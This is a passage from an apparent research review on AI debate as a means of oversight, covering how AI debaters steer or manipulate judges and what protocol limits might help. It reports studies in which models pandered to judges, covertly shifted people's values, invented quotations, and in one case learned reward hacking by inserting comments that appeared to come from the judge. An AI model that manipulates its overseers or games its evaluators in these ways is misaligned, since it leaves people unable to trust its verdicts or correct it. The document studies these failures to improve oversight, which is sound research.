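AI systems can already collect the kind of information debaters would need. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), language models interviewed people about their opinions and brought out reasons a standard questionnaire had missed. Respondents rated the AI interviewer above the scale's midpoint for impartiality. However, people can find an AI system impartial and still leave the conversation with a changed view.

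In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had UK adults talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The study had 616 participants, including a comparison group who recorded their own views without talking to the model. With no position to defend, the model still moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, relative to the comparison group. When told to maintain that position, it moved them 0.96 points, and when told to maintain the opposite one, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. Participants found the three versions about equally persuasive, so their impressions were a poor guide to how much the model had influenced them.

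The shift in the first version may not have come from the model's questions, because GPT-4o also introduced new facts or examples in 73% of conversations, even though it had no position to defend. People who only recorded their views barely changed them, which suggests that stating an opinion has little effect unless someone responds.

A conversation can also change which values seem important. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. Others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with the readers, those who had a conversation put more weight on personal interests and less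 on social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had disappeared by the next task, but the judge in a debate gives the verdict before the effect has time to fade.

A chatbot that tries to change someone's values may have a longer effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their judgements changed and remained changed two weeks later, although they hadn't noticed the attempt. Conversations with a control chatbot had no such effect. The sample is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a dishonest debater is more like the persuasive chatbot than the control.

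Questions may still be less persuasive than statements. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people evaluating information with an AI system's help changed their answers in 62.8% of cases when it asked them probing questions and in 79.8% when it gave them direct answers. Participants who couldn't answer a question tended to keep their opinion. The task didn't involve questions of values, which have no direct answer for people to check themselves against.

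A framing that clashes with a judge's values can also backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 336 people the same facts about US defence spending in different value framings. The framings moved people's preferred budgets on average. But about a third of conservatives who talked to a chatbot that favoured cuts became more committed to their original position, as did over half of liberals who talked to one that favoured increases. The study was exploratory and covered one issue. If the pattern holds more widely, even a dishonest debater has good reason to learn the judge's values before choosing a framing.

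### A test for steering

A judge needs a way to tell whether a debater has discovered the judge's view or created it. One test is whether the judge would have given the same answer if the other debater or a neutral party had asked.

| Who asks | Question |
|---|---|
| Debater for accepting chemotherapy | "You wouldn't want to give up five months with your family, would you?" |
| Debater for declining it | "You wouldn't want to spend your last months in hospital, would you?" |
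| Neutral party | "What matters most to you in the time you have left?" |

A judge who names comfort as their priority in answer to all three questions probably held that view already. If they favour time with family after the first question and comfort after the second, at least one debater has steered them.

Researchers can run this test on a group by randomly assigning each person one version. In the trial by Hodges and colleagues, comfort was 18.7 percentage points more popular under the neutral wording, so at least that share of people would have answered differently under the other wording. The true share could be as high as about 50%, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. Researchers can't tell from the trial which individuals would have switched.

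Developers could test an AI judge by starting three copies from the same point in the debate and asking each a different version of the question. A single human judge is harder to test because their first answer may affect the next two. The closest substitute is probably to compare what the judge tells a debater with what they told a neutral party before the debate.

### Where the test fails

The test depends on the judge already having a view. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, researchers asked Chinese patients with advanced cancer about their goals for care. On a form with life-extending care already selected, 66.0% chose it, compared with 37.2% on a similar form with nothing selected. The researchers concluded that these patients had no deep preferences about treatment. Even a neutral question helps create such a judge's answer, so that answer isn't a true view to measure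 the others against. If the judge's answers vary, this shows that they are undecided, but not that either debater misled them. The test is therefore least informative for undecided judges, who are probably the easiest to steer and so need it most.

Some answers depend on who is asking. Klein and colleagues found that people agreed more with a quotation about rebellion when they believed it came from George Washington rather than Osama bin Laden (a difference of 0.32 standard deviations). A judge who distrusts one debater might likewise give it a guarded answer to a fair question. Researchers could check for this by changing only the asker's name.

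A debater's question can also change the judge's answer for a good reason. A patient might reconsider declining chemotherapy when asked "Who would look after you at home?" because they had never thought about that. The other debater would have had no reason to ask. The test would count the change as steering, although the patient may be glad to have been asked. It would be fairer to check whether the patient keeps the new answer after hearing the other debater's best question.

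A judge's consistent answers can be misleading too, if everyone who asks has the same slant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people's priorities in the same direction in the experiment by Rahman, Sadek and Desai. Two AI debaters and a neutral AI interviewer might all present chemotherapy as a choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one. A judge who mainly wanted to avoid burdening their family could then give all three the same answer without mentioning that concern.

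The test also checks only the judge's answer, not how a debater uses it. A judge may sincerely tell anyone who asks that comfort matters most, but a debater can still exaggerate this into a refusal of any treatment that causes pain. The judge can correct the exaggeration only if they notice it before giving a verdict.

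## Does an opposing debater cancel the advantage?

An opposing debater can cancel much of the advantage, because both sides can read and use what the judge reveals. The protection is weakest when the judge's intuition favours the wrong answer, since the dishonest debater then gains more from knowing it than the honest one does. In a trial with judges who held views about COVID-19, AI systems misled them far less often when an opponent was present. But nobody has measured how much of this protection comes from the opponent seeing the judge's remarks.

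### Why an opponent might be enough

Suppose a judge deciding how a city should spend its health budget remarks that fairness matters to them. The dishonest debater can recast its case in terms of fairness, but so can the honest one, so neither gains an advantage. In the earlier example, the debater that probed the judge got the whole benefit of learning the judge's type because its opponent never adapted.

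The honest debater can also expose pandering. If the other side argued about cost in the first round and switched to fairness as soon as the judge mentioned it, the honest debater can quote both speeches and ask what changed. A debater that expects this has a reason not to pander.

However, exposing a framing is harder than exposing a lie. A debater can refute a false quotation by producing the real one. If a debater complains that its opponent chose words to please the judge, the opponent can answer that the words are still true, and the judge may be glad that somebody addressed their concern. The complaint also takes up space that the honest debater needs for evidence.

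### An example with two debaters

Suppose the debate is about a factual question, such as whether a walk-in clinic or a citywide blood pressure programme would prevent more strokes over the next ten years. The correct answer is the programme, so its advocate is the honest debater. The table gives invented figures for how often the honest debater wins, which is also the judge's accuracy.

| What the judge reveals | Neither debater adapts | Only the honest debater adapts | Only the dishonest debater adapts | Both adapt |
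|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wish for concrete cases instead of statistics | 70% | 78% | 62% | 70% |
| A misreading that a quotation can correct | 70% | 82% | 66% | 78% |
| An intuition that favours the wrong answer | 70% | 74% | 56% | 60% |

Either side can supply concrete cases, so the first judge's remark helps both equally and accuracy stays at 70%. The second judge wrongly believes the programme covers only people who already have a doctor. The honest debater can quote the plan to correct this, while the dishonest one can only repeat the mistake and risk being contradicted. The third judge says a clinic must prevent more strokes because it treats people who are already ill. The dishonest debater builds its whole case on this claim, and the honest debater has to explain that people with dangerously high blood pressure often feel well and would never visit a clinic.

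If *a* is accuracy when neither debater adapts, *h* is the number of points the honest debater gains by adapting, and *d* is the number the dishonest debater gains, then

Accuracy when both adapt = *a* + *h* − *d*

Assuming each side's gain doesn't depend on what the other does, accuracy falls only if *d* is larger than *h*. The same assumption means that adapting helps each debater whether or not its opponent adapts, so training should lead both to adapt. The effect of letting the judge speak is then the difference between the first and last columns of figures.

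The same debaters will face judges with different problems. If every debate involved either a correctable misreading or a false intuition, letting the judge speak would raise accuracy by 8 points in the first case and lower it by 10 in the second. It would therefore lower average accuracy if false intuitions made up more than 44% of debates.

The honest debater can change the result by showing the judge that the other side is exploiting a mistaken hunch. If doing this with the third judge eliminates the dishonest debater's 14-point gain, the honest debater would have to succeed in about 71% of such debates to bring accuracy back to 70%.

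### When does the dishonest debater gain more?

A judge's false intuition is dangerous partly because the dishonest debater can agree with it in one sentence, while the honest debater may need several to explain why it is wrong. Short speeches make this worse. The dishonest debater also gains more when the judge can't check the honest debater's correction, for example when it rests on a statistical argument instead of a passage that anyone can read.

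The honest debater may also adapt badly, because it doesn't understand why the judge is confused or because it overreaches to please the judge. Michael and colleagues found that in 8% of wrongly judged human debates, or about two, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. In at least one debate, the honest debater had lied on purpose, thinking this would help. An honest debater that bends the facts to suit the judge can therefore lose by adapting, which makes *h* negative.

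The balance shifts the other way when the judge's doubt rests on a plain factual mistake and the evidence is easy to show, as in the Pashkov debate. Many questions will involve both kinds of problem, so experiments are needed to determine whether *d* exceeds *h*.

### More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

Khan and colleagues tested a related question, whether the honest debater gains more when both debaters become more persuasive. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some wrote several drafts of each speech, and a separate model picked the one most likely to win the judge's approval. Like the judge, that model couldn't see the story, so it selected for what would persuade someone without access to it. Other debaters revised their drafts after criticism from another model.

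The debaters then played a tournament, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Khan and colleagues gave each debater Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer. The ratings predict the honest debater's chance of winning:

Chance that the honest debater wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((dishonest rating − honest rating)/400))

The expected win rate depends only on the difference between the debaters' ratings. An honest debater that leads by 100 points should win 64% of the time, and one that leads by 200 should win 76%. If both debaters improve by 100 points, accuracy doesn't change, just as equal gains cancel in the health example.

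Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When copies of the same model debated each other on a fresh set of questions, judge accuracy rose with the model's overall rating. The pattern also held when one model chose the drafts and a different model judged the debate.

In consultancy, by contrast, choosing the most persuasive drafts helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer, and judge accuracy fell. Whether greater persuasiveness helps or harms the judge therefore seems to depend on having an opponent, at least on these questions.

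This is good evidence that *h* can exceed *d*, but the debaters were skilled at persuading judges in general and didn't tailor their speeches to what they had learned of an individual judge's views. They could also back their claims with verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without these, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct. The models had also received training that encourages honesty, which may have made them weaker advocates for wrong answers. Training can change a debater's behavior much more than choosing between drafts can, as Google DeepMind's experiment showed when its critics learned to invent quotations.

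### Opponents and judges with opinions

The COVID-19 trial by Rahman and colleagues is more relevant here because the judges had opinions and could write to the AIs in both debate and consultancy. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. The AI debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o and could adapt to what the judges wrote.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
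|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The protection is easiest to see among mainstream judges who started with the right answer. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, these judges changed their minds in 60.5% of sessions. In debates, where one side also argued for the wrong answer, they changed their minds only about 13% of the time. That figure is the share of all mainstream debates in which the judge went from right to wrong (8.6%) divided by the share in which the judge began right (64.2%).

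An opposing debater made judges harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. When a consultant argued for the right answer, 74.7% of judges who had started with the wrong one switched to it. In debates, 61.5% of the least confident of these judges switched, compared with 33.3% of the most confident. Accuracy still rose because more judges moved from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear only for mainstream judges, who finished 15.2 points higher with debate. Among sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2), because they improved in consultancy too. The comparison also somewhat favours debate, because the judges in the debates were more practised and more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly for their thoughtful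 engagement and clear reasoning.

The debaters in this trial may also have pandered very little, leaving an opponent little to counteract. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Both models found that debaters used conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of cases and rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to the judge's psychological needs. A debater trained to exploit a judge's remarks might behave differently.

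Their experiment with AI judges comes closer to comparing the first and last columns of the invented table. GPT-4o played judges with the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. The judges were 78.5% accurate when both debaters received the judge's profile and an instruction to use it, and 77.3% accurate when neither did. This suggests that giving both sides the same information did not reduce accuracy on average.

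The result is limited as evidence about people, because an AI model playing a sceptic may not resist evidence as a real sceptic would, and the judge was the same model as the debaters. Rahman and colleagues also didn't test debates in which only one side had the profile. The two accuracies could therefore be similar because GPT-4o used the profile poorly, rather than because the opposing debater cancelled its effect.

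### Silent judges improved too

In the trial by Carro and colleagues, the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that couldn't adapt to individual judges because they knew nothing about them. Accuracy still rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate.

The questions were about developments such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. Before seeing a specific claim, each judge chose between a true and a false general statement, for instance that people had built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they hadn't. After debate, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges who chose the true statement, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who chose the false one. Debate therefore helped judges who started with a mistaken belief, though they were still wrong more often than right. The gain was statistically significant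 for the whole sample, but not for either group alone.

Chance could explain part of the rise, because a group that starts below 50% would improve if its members guessed again. But the changes weren't random. Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong specific answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one.

Neither trial compared silent judges with judges who could speak, so they can't isolate the effect of speaking. Their judges also had different amounts to reveal. Most people had heard arguments about COVID-19 before, whereas few would have had firm views about mirror molecules. A sceptical judge who reveals a long-held distrust of vaccines gives a debater more to exploit than a judge who has just guessed about supersonic aircraft.

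### Debate can strengthen an AI judge's false belief

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate pushed each group further towards its assigned belief. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among judges with the false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among those with the true one. The debaters didn't know which belief the judge held, so they weren't tailoring their arguments to it.

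Consultancy had the opposite effect on the same model. Accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when the judge held the false belief and fell from 92% to 75% when it held the true one. This may be because a consultant often presents only the case against the judge's belief, whereas a debate always includes a case for it. In a debate, a judge inclined to keep its belief can adopt the arguments of the debater who supports it. An opponent's presence alone can't cancel this effect, because the judge discounts the opponent's arguments.

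Other models behaved differently. With the false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. GPT-4o improved overall, from 53.8% to 60.9%. The instructions may account for some of this variation. Each judge was told to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its belief may have been following the first instruction instead of failing to see the better argument. The human judges with false beliefs moved towards the truth, so Claude Sonnet 4's results don't show that debate entrenches people's beliefs.

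### Opponents often fail to dislodge a false intuition

The errors that Michael and colleagues recorded show that an opponent helps with some problems but may not help with others. In consultancy, the most common error was failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. That error isn't on their list for debates, since an honest opponent can produce the evidence itself.

An opposing debater had much less effect on appeals to a false intuition. The dishonest debater had used one in 29% of the wrongly judged debates, compared with 24% of the wrongly judged consultancies. Because judges made fewer errors in debates, it is fairer to compare shares of all sessions. Such appeals contributed to errors in roughly 7 of 154 debates (4.5%) and 6 of 96 consultancies (6.3%), a difference too small to support a conclusion.

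Even against a skilled opponent who saw the same comments and credences from the judge, the dishonest debater could win by agreeing with the judge's mistaken hunch. Sometimes the judge may have overlooked the honest debater's reply. In 38% of the wrongly judged debates, the judge missed a clear argument the honest debater had made.

These figures come only from debates that ended in the wrong verdict, so they don't show how often a judge voiced a false intuition and the honest debater corrected it. There may have been many such debates among the 84% that judges got right, in which case speaking up helped those judges overall.

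### Manipulation without a reply

The detective debates by Liu and colleagues give an idea of how much one debater can gain if the other doesn't adapt. The researchers started with an ordinary debate about each of four stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, made its case, and then answered its opponent.

The researchers then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal to exploit a common bias. For each of the four ordinary debates and each of four biases, they did this twice for the side accusing the real culprit and twice for the other side. Including the ordinary debates, this produced 68 debates. The 369 participants earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

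| What the altered side did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Moved facts around so that early information would anchor the judge | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Used logical fallacies | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Added technical or legal jargon | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Argued at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

The combined shift of 8.6 points was statistically significant, but none of the individual shifts was. The largest came from longer speeches, which also contained an additional reason, so some of that shift may have been a sensible response to a fuller argument.

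The unaltered side never responded to the tactics or used them itself, so the result corresponds to the columns in the health example where only one debater adapts. It shows that having an opposing case isn't enough to neutralise manipulation, but it doesn't show what an opponent could do if it noticed the tactics.

The study also doesn't show whether the tactics help dishonest debaters more than honest ones, because its main analysis estimates a single shift for both. If the tactics helped both equally, the gains would cancel when both debaters used them, but the judge would have to read two worse arguments. Liu and colleagues also suggest that tactics personalised to the judge could be more powerful.

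Exposing the tactic might reduce its advantage. Of the 88 participants who correctly identified the side with the altered speeches after the verdict, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. But voting against a side may have made people more willing to call it biased. An experiment in which the opponent sometimes points out the tactic would separate these explanations.

The order of speeches might also matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed order, so the difference may only mean that two of the four stories were easier. By contrast, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that an AI judge favoured the second debater in five of six pairings of models when that debater could read the first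 one's speech before replying. An opponent offers less protection if it cannot answer the speech that exploits the judge's latest remark.

### What if both debaters want to agree with the judge?

An opponent can cancel the advantage only if somebody defends the answer the judge dislikes. In the same 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues let AI models choose which side to argue on questions without a correct answer, such as moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their own views and kept the 145 questions on which each model answered consistently. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For example, if a model put duty above retribution, the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice.

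The models often abandoned their own view and chose the side that the judge seemed to favour. They rarely changed sides when they had no description of the judge. Expecting an opponent didn't reliably make them switch sides less often. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but GPT-4o and o3 switched more often in debate.

Switching may not have been a good strategy, because models were more persuasive in both debate and consultancy when they defended their own view. But this doesn't show how well pandering would work on a judge who held the described views, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to stay objective. It also tended to choose the same answer to a question no matter which model argued for it, so its own opinions probably affected many verdicts. Since the questions had no correct answers, the experiment couldn't measure accuracy.

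When a model chose its side, Carro and colleagues automatically gave the other debater the opposing one. Under the original 2018 rules, two debaters who learn what the judge believes before choosing their answers may both endorse it, so the judge would hear no case against a mistaken belief. Assigning opposing sides in advance prevents this.

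## Which limits on the exchange would help, and what would each cost?

Of the possible protections, hiding the judge's running credence probably disrupts the exchange least, because the judge can still ask questions without reporting a credence. Stricter limits hide more of the judge's views, but they also make it harder for the honest debater to find out what the judge has misunderstood. Nobody has tested most of these limits against debaters that try to exploit the judge, so much of this comparison rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

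### A silent judge

If the judge says nothing until the verdict, the debaters learn nothing about that particular judge, but they can still use what they know about judges in general. Participants in the detective debates run by Liu and colleagues only read the speeches, and biased speeches still influenced their verdicts. Only 30% could say afterwards which side had used the biased tactics, and 11% could name the type of tactic.

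Keeping the judge silent does the most harm when judges' doubts vary widely. Suppose each judge holds one of twelve equally common doubts, and a debater can answer two per speech. Over three speeches, an honest debater with a silent judge can answer six, so half of the judges never hear a reply to their own doubt. A judge who states the doubt after the first round can get an answer in the second. If there were only five common doubts, the honest debater could answer them all without prompting, and the judge's silence would do no harm.

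This may be one reason Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy in static and interactive debate, since a question about a short story raises few doubts. People have many more reasons for rejecting a claim about vaccines, so silence could do more harm there.

### Questions allowed, credences sealed

The judge could ask questions without revealing their credence, as in the interactive debates of Khan and colleagues. The debaters would no longer see exactly how confident the judge is or how much each round changed this. But they would also find it harder to tell whether a point had succeeded, and so whether to move on or look for better evidence. The judge could still give some of that feedback by saying "I accept that the quotation is genuine" without saying who is winning.

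Judges should still record their credences where the debaters can't see them. Researchers could then check which round changed a judge's mind, and whether a debater had just asked a leading question.

Hiding the judge's credence from the debaters does little if the judge writes "I'm leaning towards A" in the next comment. A rule or an automatic filter could remove such remarks, but the wording of a question can also reveal a leaning. A filter might turn "Why should residents breathe fumes so that shoppers can park?" into "How would closing the centre to cars affect air quality and trade?" The new wording hides the judge's sympathy for the residents, but it also hides the objection that the debater opposing closure needs to answer.

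### Courts that disclose a leaning on purpose

Some courts disclose the judge's credence before the argument instead of sealing it. In California, many trial judges publish a tentative ruling on a motion the day before the hearing, so both sides can read how the judge expects to decide and why. In some courts, the tentative ruling becomes final unless a party gives notice that it wants to argue.

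Tentative rulings save time and let the lawyers focus on the reasons that matter to the judge. But a judge who has written out a view may become reluctant to abandon it, which would make the hearing a formality. Counting how often final rulings differ from tentative ones wouldn't settle whether this happens, because a low rate of change could mean either that judges are stubborn or that they were usually right the first time.

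Section 139 of the German Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to give the parties hints. The court must discuss the facts and the law with them as far as necessary, and ask questions. If a party has evidently overlooked a point or thought it irrelevant, the court generally can't base its decision on that point without raising it and letting the parties respond. The court must give its hints as early as possible and put them on record.

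The main purpose is to prevent surprise decisions, and the main objection is that the judge may not stay neutral. For example, a judge who remarks that a claim may be too old to enforce gives the defendant an argument it hadn't made.

A debate could borrow the German rule without publishing every change in the judge's credence. A judge who was about to decide on a ground that neither debater had discussed would have to state it and allow one more round. This would address a problem in the human debates of Michael and colleagues, where some judges switched to the wrong side and stopped before anyone could answer their new reasoning. The drawbacks are that the debate takes an extra round and that a dishonest debater can also respond to the ground the judge discloses.

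Courts are only a loose comparison. A lawyer who misleads a court risks professional punishment, and the losing side can often appeal, whereas an AI debater may face no penalty except losing the debate.

### Barring debaters from questioning the judge

Barring debaters from asking the judge questions would stop the most obvious probes, such as leading questions and forced choices between principles. Debaters could still try a framing and watch how the judge reacts, so the rule works best when the judge says little. It would also be awkward to enforce, because a question like "Who could object to cleaner air?" may be rhetorical.

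The rule would also prevent useful questions. A debater arguing about chemotherapy may need to know whether the patient has someone to look after them at home. As a compromise, debaters could send such questions to a neutral party, who would decide whether they are relevant, reword them and give both debaters the answer. The neutral party might introduce its own bias, but it has no stake in the verdict.

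No published experiment seems to have tested a ban on questions to the judge, but Khan and colleagues tested a much harsher limit on what debaters may say. Using GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and judge, they compared debates containing only quotations from the story, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters could lie more easily without quotations.

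A debater limited to quotations can't ask a leading question or describe the evidence in loaded terms, but it can still choose misleading passages. The researchers kept arguments in their main experiments because they are more natural for human readers and closer to real use. The limit would be even harder to apply to a medical or political question, where no single text contains the answer and someone has to explain how the evidence fits together.

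### Questions fixed in advance

The judge could choose questions from a list instead of writing them. If the list has eight questions, each choice reveals at most three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. A written comment can reveal far more. But a debater needs only one bit to learn whether the judge cares more about cost or fairness, which may be what the debater most wants to know.

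If every judge asked the same questions in the same order, even this leak would stop, because the debaters would learn nothing about the particular judge. Judges might ask both sides for their best evidence, the strongest fact against their own case, and a reply to each of the opponent's claims. But a judge couldn't follow up on an evasive answer. In the Pashkov debate, the judge had overlooked a mention of arms in a quotation, and no standard question would have revealed that mistake to the honest debater.

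A private checklist partly avoids this drawback because it guides the judge's thinking without restricting the questions. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They cite research by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich on how courtroom judges rely on intuition, and report that checklists and similar aids have made different judges' decisions more consistent. But judges who share a bias could still agree on the wrong answer after following a checklist.

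In the detective study, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. Directing judges to physical evidence might help. But the participants who noticed it may have been more careful readers who would have done better anyway.

Giving the judge written criteria doesn't stop a trained AI system from looking for weaknesses in the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge assessing a lone model's solution was told to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result from elsewhere without proving it. The model still learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge.

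### A neutral record of the judge's values

A neutral interviewer could ask about the judge's values and situation before the debate and give both sides the same summary. The debaters would know, for example, that the patient wants to attend a wedding, but neither would have chosen how to ask. The summary would leave out which answer the judge currently favours. This would protect the judge only partly, because a debater could often guess that answer from the judge's values.

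Judges in American competitive school debating have a similar custom of publishing "paradigms", which state how they judge and which arguments they welcome. *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?*, a podcast episode from the free-speech organisation FIRE, gives examples of judges who also disclose their politics, including one who warns debaters, "I will listen to conservative-leaning arguments, but be careful".

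The episode discusses complaints that such judging has put some arguments off limits. Telling both sides what the judge thinks has this drawback even when neither side gains an unfair advantage. If both debaters know that the judge dislikes an argument, they may both avoid it, even though it might be the best reason for the correct answer.

The summary could reduce this problem by including the judge's goals but leaving out which arguments or political groups they dislike. For example, it could include "I want to be well enough to travel in June" so that the honest debater knows what to address, and omit "I don't trust drug companies," which a dishonest debater could exploit. However, the honest debater may also need to know about that distrust.

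The only direct evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, whose AI judges were about as accurate when both debaters had the judge's profile as when neither did. Those profiles included beliefs about COVID-19, so they disclosed more than a record of values would. A human judge's priorities may also change during the debate, leaving both sides to argue from an outdated summary, so the judge should be able to correct it between rounds.

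### One party asks and another decides

If one party questions the debaters and another gives the verdict, the debaters can study only the questioner. The other party's doubts stay hidden unless the questioner happens to share them.

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing this in their static consultancy, where GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a human gave the verdict. Accuracy did not differ significantly from that in interactive consultancy, where the human did both.

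The comparison with debate suggests that people may have done slightly better in consultancy when they asked their own questions. Accuracy in static and interactive debate was identical, but debate's advantage over consultancy was clearer in the static version (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048). If each version had about 240 judgements, those p-values would correspond to gaps of about 11 and 6.5 percentage points under a standard test. Consultancy accuracy would then have been roughly 77% with the split roles and 81% when people asked their own questions. These are rough estimates, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

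The result therefore shows no large drawback to splitting the roles, but no benefit either. The consultants weren't trained to exploit their questioner, judges of a science fiction story have few convictions to hide, and there was no opposing debater. In a debate, the split would protect the decider from both sides, but the honest debater would be answering the questioner's doubts rather than the decider's.

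Another result from the same study suggests that hiding the judge's preferences can make verdicts less accurate. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates less accurately when GPT-4-Base had chosen the debaters' drafts than when GPT-4-Turbo had chosen them itself. Perhaps the honest debater made better use of information about the judge than the dishonest one did. But GPT-4-Base strongly favoured answers in one position on the page, so it may just have been worse at choosing drafts.

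In some American courts, a juror who wants to question a witness writes the question down, and the trial judge decides whether it is proper before putting it to the witness. This screens out improper questions, but it doesn't hide the juror's interests from the lawyers, who still learn what the juror asked.

In field experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod randomly assigned real trials to either allow or forbid questions from jurors. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed, and the researchers found little sign that these jurors became advocates for one side. But because no one knew the correct verdicts in these trials, the experiments couldn't show whether questions led to more correct verdicts.

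### A jury with silent members

A jury could let one member question the debaters while the others listen and vote. The debaters would learn about the member who speaks, but they would need a majority of the votes to win.

As an invented example, suppose three jurors vote independently and each would be right 70% of the time. The majority is right in 78% of debates. One juror then reveals a false intuition, and the debaters' responses lower that juror's accuracy to 60%. The majority is still right 74% of the time, a loss of 4 points instead of the 10 a lone judge would lose. But if the silent jurors share the intuition, all three fall to 60% and the majority is right only 65% of the time, a bigger loss than the lone judge's. The silent jurors therefore need to have different biases from the one who speaks.

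Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper on judge hacking in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata similarly argue that a diverse jury could reduce the risk, but that a larger jury wouldn't help if its members shared the same errors. The three also ask how well jurors' confidence reflects their accuracy, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether people and AI systems should serve on the same jury.

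Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. Their human jurors each read a finished debate and answered individually, and the researchers later combined the answers into votes. With a simple majority vote, accuracy would have risen from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each juror's confidence, it would have risen from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Most of this rise comes from the debate itself. Individual jurors were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so voting added only one to four points. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups, in which case weighted voting was right in 47 and simple voting in 45, which is little reason to prefer one method over the other.

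Voting helped more in the study by Khan and colleagues, where combining up to six human verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This fits what independent votes would produce, since three independent jurors who are each right 88% of the time reach a correct majority 96% of the time. Voting gains little when individual jurors are barely better than chance. If each of the three is right 61% of the time, the majority is right only 66% of the time.

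Letting human jurors talk to each other did not improve their accuracy. In groups of two to four people, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after a discussion. Discussion could also weaken the protection that silent members provide, because a juror whom the debaters have won over might persuade the others.

Carro and colleagues set up panels of three AI jurors, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and gave each juror either a true or a false general belief. When the panel had to reach a consensus, jurors in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when panels of seven jurors, drawn from several models and assigned different backgrounds, held a discussion without having to reach a consensus. The researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so it is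 unclear which helped.

The experiments support collecting separate votes from varied jurors. But none of these jurors spoke to the debaters, so the experiments don't show how well silent jurors resist a debater that has studied a talkative one. Justice Thomas rarely spoke on the US Supreme Court, yet his votes tended to follow his colleagues' questions, which gives some reason for caution. A jury also takes several people's time for each verdict.

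### Measuring how much a protocol rewards the truth

A comparison of these limits needs a measure of how much a debater gains by defending the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose the agent score difference:

Agent score difference = log(*p*<sub>true</sub>) − log(*p*<sub>false</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after an AI system has argued for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after an AI system has argued for that one. If a judge believes a truthful consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to one. In a debate where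 identical debaters write simultaneously, a single transcript contains the arguments for both answers, so *p*<sub>false</sub> is 1 − *p*<sub>true</sub>.

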